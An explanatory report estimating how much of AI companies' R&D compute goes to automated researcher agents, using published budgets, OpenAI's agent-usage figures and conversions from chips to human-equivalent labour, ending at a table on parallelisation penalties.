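# Automated AI researcher agents as a use of R&D compute, and their effect on the pace of software progress

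## What R&D compute is and where researcher agents fit in it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need researchers to come up with ideas and write code, and computer chips to test those ideas. In the last few years they have begun to hand some of the researchers' work to AI systems. A researcher agent is a language model connected to ordinary software tools that let it read files, write code, start jobs on a computing cluster and analyse the results, with little or no human help. The agents run on the same chips as the experiments they start. A company that wants more research from its agents therefore has to cut another use of its chips, and which use it cuts affects how fast its models improve.

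### Chip-hours, FLOP and H100-equivalents

"Compute" is the field's word for the processing work that chips do. Its simplest unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), so people usually speak of GPU-hours. Researchers also count the arithmetic itself in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. No job keeps a chip at its peak speed throughout, so converting one unit into the other requires the utilisation, the fraction of the peak that a job achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert FLOP into dollars like this:

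cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a chip made by Nvidia, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a training job of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million. At 10% utilisation, the same job needs 2.8 million GPU-hours and costs $5.6 million. Research jobs usually run at lower utilisation than the big training runs because experiments fail, wait for each other and need debugging. A company can therefore spend half its chip budget on experiments and get much less than half of its FLOP from them.

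Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. The conversion rate depends on the job, because training is usually limited by a chip's arithmetic speed and text generation by how fast the chip can read its memory. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, uses a separate unit for each. It rates one hypothetical 2027 chip at 100 H100s for arithmetic and 200 for memory speed, so the chip would replace twice as many H100s when running agents as when training models.

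### What a company does with its chips

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the model with its parameters fixed and produces text in tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less. Customer chats and researcher agent sessions are both inference.

Training itself now includes a lot of inference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, once took 90–99% of all training compute, and that developers now also rely on later stages. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference.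 Developers also use existing models to write text, called synthetic data, for training new models.

| Use of the chips | What runs on them | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Inference on released models | Serving compute |
| Final training runs | Training of a model that the company will release or use | R&D compute |
| Experiments | Trial training runs, often small, that test an idea | R&D compute: experiment compute |
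| Evaluation | Tests of what a trained or half-trained model can do | R&D compute: experiment compute |
| Data generation | Models that write or filter training data | R&D compute |
| Rollouts | Graded attempts for reinforcement learning | Same category as the training run they feed |
| Researcher agents | Inference for coding, planning and analysis | R&D compute: agent compute |
| Monitoring | Models that check other models' inputs and outputs | Depends on what they check |

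R&D compute is all the chip time a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. Denain and Wu found that final training runs, which produce the named models, took a minority of the R&D compute budget at the three companies for which they had figures, although people outside the field often equate R&D compute with these runs. Experiment compute is the part used to test ideas through trial runs and evaluations, whether a person or an agent launched them. Agent compute is the part used to run the agents themselves, excluding the experiments they launch.

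### One working session of a researcher agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, recorded one agent's work over about ten weeks at University College Dublin. They had a single off-the-shelf language model try to improve the design of an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The agent began each session by reading a log of everything tried so far. It then proposed one change, recorded its reason, edited the code or a settings file, and checked that the new design stayed within the limits on size and computation. After that it submitted a training job to the cluster and stopped. A small script resumed the agent when the job ended. The agent then read the accuracy from the training log, recorded it, and compared it with the best result so far. It kept the change if it had helped, and otherwise restored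 the old code and started again.

In its twenty-first change, the agent switched off two techniques that mix training images together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, rose from 94.11% to 94.79%, and the agent kept the change. It then switched off the remaining techniques for altering the images. Accuracy fell to 94.24%, and the agent undid that change.

Each of these attempts used two kinds of compute. The agent used tokens to read the log, make edits and interpret results, which is agent compute. The training job occupied a GPU, typically for a couple of hours, which is experiment compute. In Dublin, the GPU belonged to a shared university cluster, and a model provider charged for the tokens or rationed them. In a company that makes its own models, both kinds of compute come from the same stock of chips.

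The experiments used most of the compute in this case. Over the whole programme, the agent submitted about 150 jobs, which took about 2,400 GPU-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't count the agent's tokens but estimated that it used tens of millions. AI 2027's figures for a very large model imply about 100 tokens a second for each H100's worth of memory bandwidth. At that rate, 50 million tokens take about 140 chip-hours, or about 6% of what the experiments used. This calculation is rough, but the agent's share would still be small even if it were off by a factor of three. The agent generated no tokens for about 90% of the ten weeks, while jobs were queued or training, partly because Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time to keep cause and effect clear. A company in a hurry would run many agents and jobs in parallel.

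Token counts are also a poor guide to chip time. In a blog post on its Dynamo software, NVIDIA reports that a coding agent calls its model hundreds of times in a session and sends the full conversation history with each call. After the first call, the chips read 85–97% of that history from a cache instead of processing it again. A session can therefore include a very large number of input tokens, only a small share of which require new computation.

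### Why "internal inference" is not agent compute

The Dublin experiment divides cleanly into tokens and training, but other jobs do not. An agent fixing a bug in a training script uses the chips in the same way as a model fixing a practice bug during reinforcement learning, and only the purpose differs. If the company later trains a model on the agent's transcripts, the agent's session counts as both research and data generation.

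*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of their chip use, with every logged job sorted into four types. External inference serves customers, monitoring checks other workloads, and R&D jobs run research code on datasets. The fourth type, internal inference, is the company's own use of its models, defined here to include evaluations, internal coding agents and reinforcement-learning rollouts.

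A published figure for internal inference would thus cover a good deal besides agents. Suppose a company reported that internal inference took 20% of its chips. Rollouts could account for 15 points of that and agents for 3, or the other way round, and nobody outside could tell. Even the coding agents within the figure need not be doing research, since some of them will be fixing the billing system. At the same time the figure would miss the trial runs that agents start, because those count as R&D jobs. Nor would the public summary that Dean and Larsen propose settle the matter. It divides R&D into work that makes models more capable and work that does not, so an agent that improves a training method lands in the same box as the training runs. (The percentages in their sample disclosure are made up for illustration.)

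Their underlying log would be more useful. Each R&D entry records which agent, if any, started the job, and each internal inference entry links to the R&D jobs it launched. With those links, an auditor could add up the chip time any agent session used, both directly and through the jobs it launched.

### The loop from compute to better agents

Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis that go into research, whoever does them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Agents can take over parts of each stage. The research produces software progress, which is improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gives more capability from the same chips. The Dublin agent's twenty-first change, which made a classifier more accurate without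 new hardware, was a very small piece of this progress.

When the thing under improvement is the kind of model that drives the agents, the process feeds itself:

1. Compute runs agents.
2. The agents supply research labour.
3. Labour and experiments together yield better software.
4. Better software yields more agents, or better ones, from the same chips.

The third step needs both inputs, because an idea has to be tested before it can improve anything. The speed of the fourth step depends on the kind of improvement. If researchers halve the chip time needed for each token, the company can run twice as many agents within days. If they find a better way to train, the agents usually benefit only after another training run, which may take months.

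The speed of the feedback loop affects takeoff speed, the rate at which AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. The loop does not guarantee acceleration. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case the gains shrink even as the number of agents grows. Chan and colleagues describe the same feedback but call the empirical evidence for it limited. They expect that compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow it.

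### Labour that runs on chips

Until recently, a company spent money on salaries for research labour and on chips for experiments. The two competed for money but not for chip time. Agents change this because they run on chips. A company's stock of chips is more or less fixed over a few months, since new data centres take long to build, so each chip-hour used by agents leaves less for experiments, training runs or service to customers. In return, the company gets labour that it can copy. Hiring and training a researcher takes months, but the company can start another copy of an agent whenever it has free chips and shut it down the same day.

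*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares the cost of research directed by human experts and by language models. It uses eight small research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single H100 for the experiments on each. The expert or model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out. An attempt by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost an average of $282 for tokens and GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by a human expert, including a salary of $119 an hour. At least on these problems, which were easy to score, the model matched the experts' results with less than half the GPU time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

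At $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the H100 cost $100. If the model used its full allowance, about $180 of the $282 went on tokens, so the agents cost nearly twice as much as the experiments. In Dublin, the experiments cost far more than the agents. Neither ratio applies to a large company, because a single experiment there can use thousands of chips and because the price of tokens includes the seller's margin. But the two cases show that the split between agents and experiments depends on how big the experiments are and how much compute the agents use before each one.

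Jaffe and Sherburn did not count the tested model's tokens against the 40 hours. That suits a test of judgement, but a company has to pay for both tokens and GPU time. It may gain from paying for more tokens. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep generating text while its experiments ran, the GPU time it needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 1.38, and the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so GPU time may not have fallen.

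Extra agents can also be wasted if there is too little compute to test their ideas. AI 2027's best guess is that the agents' share of a leading company's chips will level off at a few per cent, because labour will already be abundant and a larger share would leave too little compute for experiments.

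## How much compute the agents use now

To compare a company with AI 2027's few per cent, an outsider needs to know how much it spends on R&D compute and what share of that goes to agents. Filings and press reports give a fair idea of the total. No company appears to publish the agents' share, but OpenAI has published how heavily its researchers use agents, which allows a rough estimate for October 2026. If OpenAI has 1,000 researchers, their agents used between 1% and 7% of its R&D compute, with 2.6% as the middle case.

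### Budgets in 2024 and 2025

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI's total cloud bill that year was $6.8 billion, so about three-quarters went to R&D and about a quarter to serving customers. That total probably excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers.

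Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the estimated training cost of the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for compute some months before it releases the model. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

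Both percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. Z.ai disclosed only the fees it paid to outside computing suppliers, so its actual R&D compute was probably larger and the share used for final training runs smaller. Agents use part of the R&D compute that doesn't go to final training runs. That part must have been very small in those years, because OpenAI's median researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026.

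Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute budget on reports in *The Information*, a technology news site. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute, and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after paying for inference, which implies that it spent $2.7 billion on serving compute. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, but their $6.8 billion total is close to the $7.3 billion, or 7% more, that Anthropic spent on infrastructure in 2025 according to leaked accounts described in Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026).

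| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |

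All rows except the last are out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since multiplied their spending, and their researchers only started using agents in earnest in 2026.

### Budgets in 2026

The last row comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the filing, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks that total down. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to its Claude models cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. The same subtraction gives about 52% for the first half of 2025.

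This remainder is slightly broader than R&D compute because it also includes internal uses of Claude other than research. Anthropic wrote in the filing that customer demand exceeded the compute it had available, so the low serving share does not reflect a lack of demand. Anthropic did not disclose how it divides compute between customers and research.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose again over the summer, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. If two-thirds of the third-quarter spending went to R&D, as in the first half, Anthropic was spending on R&D compute at an annual rate of about $26 billion.

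The number of chips has probably grown more slowly than the spending. Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). The market price of renting chips at short notice has also risen, to more than 40% above its February low, according to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026).

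OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent in 2025. There are only informed guesses about how OpenAI splits its compute between research and customers. Dwarkesh thinks inference now takes close to half of it, if not more, but he wrote that in a blog post he allowed himself two hours to write. If he is right, OpenAI's compute has shifted towards customers, unlike Anthropic's, which has shifted towards research.

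OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided that by the power each kind of Nvidia chip needs and estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, which implies somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents. A competitor's estimate deserves some suspicion, but this one is consistent with the known size of the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic.

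### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has published two reports on its researchers' agents, both with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). The first appeared on 6 September and mostly describes mid-August. The second appeared in November and gives figures for October. The September dollar figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

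| Agent use at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day at list price | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day at list price | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | | 5.7 |

OpenAI calculated the dollar figures by valuing the inference that each researcher's agents used at the per-token prices it charges outside developers to use its models through a programming interface (API). Nobody paid these amounts, and the chips cost OpenAI less. The figures cover only inference, as does agent compute.

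OpenAI's figures also include some agents doing work that few people would call research, because the company uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most agent use but not all of it, because staff keep changing their tools and the measurements lag behind.

Almost all of this use is new. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending, which stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 in April and $150 in June, levelled off into July, then rose steeply to about $600 in late August. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the data and found that spending had recently been doubling about once a month. Since then, growth has slowed a little for the typical researcher but not for heavy users. Between September and October, median spending rose by 62% and the 90th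 percentile by 105%.

List prices are an unreliable measure of such growth. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. A researcher whose use of Luna stayed the same would appear to use only a fifth as much after the cut. Someone who switched to a more expensive model would appear to use more, whether or not that model needed more chip time.

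Measuring agent use by running time avoids the problem of prices. OpenAI adds up the hours its researchers' agents run and divides by eight to get agent-workdays. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November publication, gives a figure of 5.7 for October and a starting value of 0.5. The starting value must date from before June, because the agents' total running time was below the staff's only until then.

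An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, not how much work it does. An agent running continuously completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays are equivalent to about one agent running continuously for each researcher, and 5.7 to about two. In practice, researchers run more agents for shorter periods. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point in the day, and over 10% had at least sixteen. These counts include subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of its task.

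OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. In January, the agents used most of their tokens to write research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown for every type of work, and especially fast for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still used a minimal fraction of the output tokens. Most of the chip time therefore seems to go to routine work around experiments, and very little to choosing which experiments to run.

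In an OpenAI staff survey, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months. This reflects how much staff value the agents, but the agents' actual share of compute could be far smaller.

### Estimating the agents' share of R&D compute

Turning daily spending into a share of R&D compute takes three steps: finding the average spending per researcher, converting it from list price to cost, and dividing by OpenAI's R&D compute.

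The average is much higher than the median, because a few people use far more than everyone else. Spending of this kind often follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve. Two percentiles are enough to fix the whole curve. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so for October:

σ = ln(23,000 ÷ 2,400) ÷ 1.28 = 1.76

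mean = 2,400 × exp(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $11,400 a day

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of spending. At list price, $11,400 a day over 250 working days comes to about $2.8 million for each researcher, or $2.8 billion for every 1,000 researchers. If spending continues at the same rate on all 365 days of the year, the total is 46% higher.

If spending is lognormally distributed, the top tenth of researchers account for more than two-thirds of it and use an average of about $78,000 a day each. People who run large groups of agents overnight may use that much, but OpenAI has not described this part of the distribution, and nothing published confirms the figure. From the two percentiles alone, we know only that the mean is at least about $3,300, which it would be if the lower half of researchers used nothing, the next 40% used exactly $2,400 and the top tenth used exactly $23,000. The mean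 could also be higher than the lognormal estimate of $11,400, if the heaviest users spend more than a lognormal curve predicts.

The running time offers a partial check on the mean. Dividing $11,400 by 5.7 agent-workdays gives $2,000 per agent-workday, or $250 for every hour that an agent runs. Long conversation histories could account for much of this. An agent that makes 300 calls in an hour and sends a history of 200,000 tokens each time would use 60 million input tokens. These would cost $120 at GPT-5.6 Terra's price of $2 per million, before any discount for cached text. A more expensive model could easily bring the total to $250. The mean is therefore possible, though it requires sessions with heavy token use.

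The second step converts list price into the cost of the chips. OpenAI's own ratio is unknown, so this estimate uses three values:

- **15%.** In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, according to the figures that Tom's Hardware took from its filing. Customers with discounts or subscriptions may pay less than list price for their tokens, in which case the cost per dollar of list price is lower still.
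- **30%.** This middle value is simply twice Anthropic's ratio. It allows for thinner margins at OpenAI and for researchers' preference for the largest models, which may cost more to run in relation to their price.
- **60%.** Anthropic's ratio in 2025, when it kept only 40% of its revenue after paying for inference. For late 2026 this is probably too high.

OpenAI's price cuts suggest that the true value differs a lot between models. If Luna's price still covers its costs after the 80% cut, those costs were at most a fifth of the old price. For Terra, the same reasoning shows only that its costs were at most four-fifths of the old price.

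The third step starts with Brockman's $50 billion. If half of it goes on R&D, as Dwarkesh's guess implies, R&D compute is $25 billion for the year. But OpenAI's spending was growing quickly, so October's agent use should be matched with October's rate of spending. If spending triples over twelve months, the October rate would be about 30% above the year's average, or an annual rate of $65 billion. Half of that is about $33 billion. If OpenAI instead spends two-thirds of its compute on R&D, as Anthropic does, the figure is $43 billion.

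| Chip cost as a share of list price | Agents' yearly cost per 1,000 researchers | Share of $25 billion | Share of $33 billion | Share of $43 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $0.43 billion | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 30% | $0.85 billion | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 60% | $1.7 billion | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The result depends most on the ratio of cost to list price, which changes it by a factor of four between the top and bottom rows of the table. The shape of the distribution matters almost as much, because with the lowest possible mean, every percentage would shrink by a factor of 3.5 and the middle case would fall to about 0.7%. The choice of R&D budget changes the result by a factor of 1.7.

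The result is proportional to the number of researchers. With 2,000 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the middle case would be 5.2% and the highest about 14%. With 500, the middle case would be 1.3%.

Under most of these assumptions, agents used a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute in October, and experiments, data generation and training used the rest.

### A check against Anthropic's agent count

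Anthropic has given a different kind of figure: about 30,000 agents running at once. A count of this kind does not measure compute. What it means in chips depends on how many tokens each agent uses, whether the count includes agents that are waiting for a job to finish, and how many of them do research at all. (The shares of 6% and 12% that Anthropic has published relate to safety work, and neither is the agents' share.)

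If all 30,000 agents write 100 tokens a second without a break, each needs about one H100, by AI 2027's figures. At $2.50 an hour each, 30,000 H100s cost about $0.66 billion a year, or 2.5% of the $26 billion that Anthropic seems to spend on R&D compute. That is very close to the middle case for OpenAI.

Converting by price gives a very different answer. OpenAI's data imply $250 per agent-hour at list prices. If chip costs are 15% of that, the chip cost of running the same 30,000 agents around the clock for a year would be nearly $10 billion, more than a third of Anthropic's R&D compute. If 30,000 is a daytime peak and the agents run for only 2,000 hours a year, the cost falls to about $2.3 billion, or 9%.

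The two methods give estimates of an agent's hourly chip time that differ by a factor of fifteen. The calculation from tokens leaves out the compute used to read long inputs, which can be considerable for coding agents even with a cache. The calculation from prices depends on the lognormal mean, and if the heaviest users at OpenAI spend less than the curve predicts, an agent-hour costs much less than $250. Anthropic's agents may also run on cheaper models or in lighter sessions than OpenAI's. The count is therefore consistent with a share of a few per cent, but also with one several times as large.

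### How quickly the share is growing

The estimate covers one month in a year of very fast growth. The lognormal calculation gives means of about $3,800 a day for the August percentiles and $5,000 for the September ones. The agents' share for 1,000 researchers would have risen from 0.9% in mid-August to 1.2% in September and 2.6% in October, assuming a fixed R&D budget of $33 billion and the middle cost ratio.

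Chip use may have grown less than spending. Between mid-August and October, the agents' running time per unit of human labour rose by a factor of 1.8, while estimated mean spending tripled. The list price of an hour of agent time therefore rose from about $150 to about $250. Longer histories or more calls would raise both the hourly price and chip use, but a switch to a model with a higher profit margin would raise only the price. The agents' chip time per researcher probably grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 3 in about two months.

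Neither rate can last long. If agent compute kept doubling every month while OpenAI's R&D compute tripled every year, the agents would go from 2.6% to all of R&D compute in about six months, leaving no chips for the experiments the agents are supposed to run. OpenAI could delay that by moving chips from serving customers to R&D, or by running the agents on smaller models that use less compute. Otherwise it has to slow the growth in agent use well before then. Median spending rose 62% in October, less steeply than the month before, which may be an early sign that this slowdown has begun.

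## How much research work a unit of agent compute buys

Agents that use 2.6% of a company's R&D compute could be doing the work of a few hundred people or of tens of thousands. The number depends on how fast the chips produce tokens, how many tokens an agent needs for a job that takes a person an hour, and how often the finished job is usable.

### From chips to human-equivalents

Two divisions turn chips into labour:

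tokens per second = usable FLOP per second ÷ FLOP per token

human-equivalents = tokens per hour ÷ tokens needed for an hour of human work

A human-equivalent is the amount of agent labour that does as much work as one person in the same time, on tasks the agent can do. Usable FLOP per second is the chips' peak speed multiplied by their utilisation. FLOP per token is about twice the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token, because each requires one multiplication and one addition (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Many large models leave most of their parameters unused for each token. Attention, which relates a new token to the text before it, adds more operations as the text gets longer.

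METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks for which it knows how long people take. These tests provide an estimate of how many tokens a model uses to do an hour of human work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes people an hour, according to Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI.

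Suppose a company runs its agents on 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 20% utilisation. The model has 100 billion active parameters, and an agent needs 360,000 tokens to do work that would take a human an hour.

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁷ usable FLOP per second

2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 1 million tokens per second

1 million × 3,600 ÷ 360,000 = 10,000 human-equivalents

If an hour of human work takes 360,000 tokens, each chip does the work of ten people, and at $2.50 per chip-hour, each human hour of work costs 25 cents. If it took 100,000 tokens, the chip would do the work of 36 people, and if it took 1 million, the work of 3.6. Because chips run 24 hours a day, 10,000 human-equivalents complete 30,000 eight-hour workdays every day.

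### Memory, batches and long conversations

Real agents get far less out of a chip than this, mainly because of memory. A model generates one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so each read takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A rack serving a single conversation could therefore generate only about 1,150 tokens a second, or 16 per chip, no matter how fast the chips can do arithmetic.

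Operators get around this by serving many conversations in one batch, because a single reading of the parameters yields a token for each conversation. In Epoch AI's formula, 100 conversations produce about 95 times the output of one. The gain stops at around 870 conversations, when arithmetic becomes the limit. Calibrating the formula against 111 real test runs lowered the estimate of the rack's maximum output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

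Long conversations are a bigger problem for agents. The model stores data about all the earlier text in the KV cache, which the chips must read for every new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so larger batches don't reduce the amount of cache data read per token. Epoch AI estimated the total output of the about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, at three input lengths. The last two columns come from dividing that output by the number of chips and assuming 360,000 tokens per human hour.

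| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Per chip | Human-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 59 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 18 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 1.5 |

The same chip does one-fortieth as much work at the longest input as at the shortest. The bottom row may be too low for coding agents, because Epoch AI calculated it as if the chip processed the whole input afresh for each request, while agents mostly reuse cached text. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, cached text made up over 85% of agents' tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. But cached text still takes up memory. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks AI chips, finds that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory so much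 that operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage. Operators also have to send each new request to the machine that already holds the conversation.

No single conversion rate covers all agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size depends on the agent's task and the model's design. AI 2027's rate of 100 tokens per second per H100 is close to the long-conversation end of the range, and would make one chip equal to one person in this example.

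### Newer chips run more agents

Because memory matters so much, the supply of agent labour can grow faster than the supply of computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold worldwide by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Their total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their total peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold over the year.

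Li's measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 equals eight of Nvidia's older H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the analysis. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up half of the world's arithmetic speed but 73% of its capacity for agents.

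These figures are modelled. When Epoch AI ran an actual model, Kimi K3, on a GB300, the hardware delivered about half of what the calculation predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the move to Blackwell brought an unusually large improvement and the next Nvidia platform should improve on it by a factor of only about 2.2. The figures also cover chips worldwide, and a company that still runs its agents on older hardware gained nothing from the change.

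### Estimates of the agent workforce

Denain, Ho and Sevilla made this conversion from chips to workers for OpenAI in October 2025. They estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day at the 5% to 30% utilisation typical of inference. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's traffic, based on four billion messages a day averaging 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% more for API customers, gave 20 trillion. Their median estimate was 19 trillion.

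The number of digital workers OpenAI could run depends on how many tokens equal a person's day of work. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. Estimates based on METR's tasks range from 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate in Epoch AI's article is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A cruder method divides OpenAI's computing speed by a guess at the speed of the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gives about 100,000. According to the article, 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the models could do only some of the tasks.

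These totals assume that OpenAI's whole inference fleet is used only for this kind of work. Worldwide counts are larger. According to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion for agents on cheap models.

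A company's own researcher agents are a much smaller group. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them went to R&D and its agents used 2.6% of that half, the agents ran on about 23,000. If those chips generated tokens at AI 2027's rate, and 360,000 tokens equaled an hour of human work, they would supply 23,000 human-equivalents, or 23 for each of 1,000 researchers.

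OpenAI's logs show an average of only about two agents running per researcher over the day. For two agents to supply the labour of 23 people, each would have to do the work of about twelve, which would require writing about 1,200 tokens a second, much faster than large models usually run. More likely, each agent uses several H100s' worth of chip time because of its long conversation history, or the agents' share of compute is below 2.6%. In either case, the labour they supply is probably well short of 23 people per researcher.

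### More copies, faster copies or longer thinking

A company can use more compute to run more agents, run each one faster, or let each one think longer about its task. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million agent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

Copies are the easiest to add, but they get in each other's way. Two copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and may test the same one before either has reported a result. Economists describe this loss with an exponent, the parallelisation penalty λ. If N copies work at once, they achieve as much as N^λ copies would without duplication:

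| Copies at once | λ = 1 (no waste) | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 16 |

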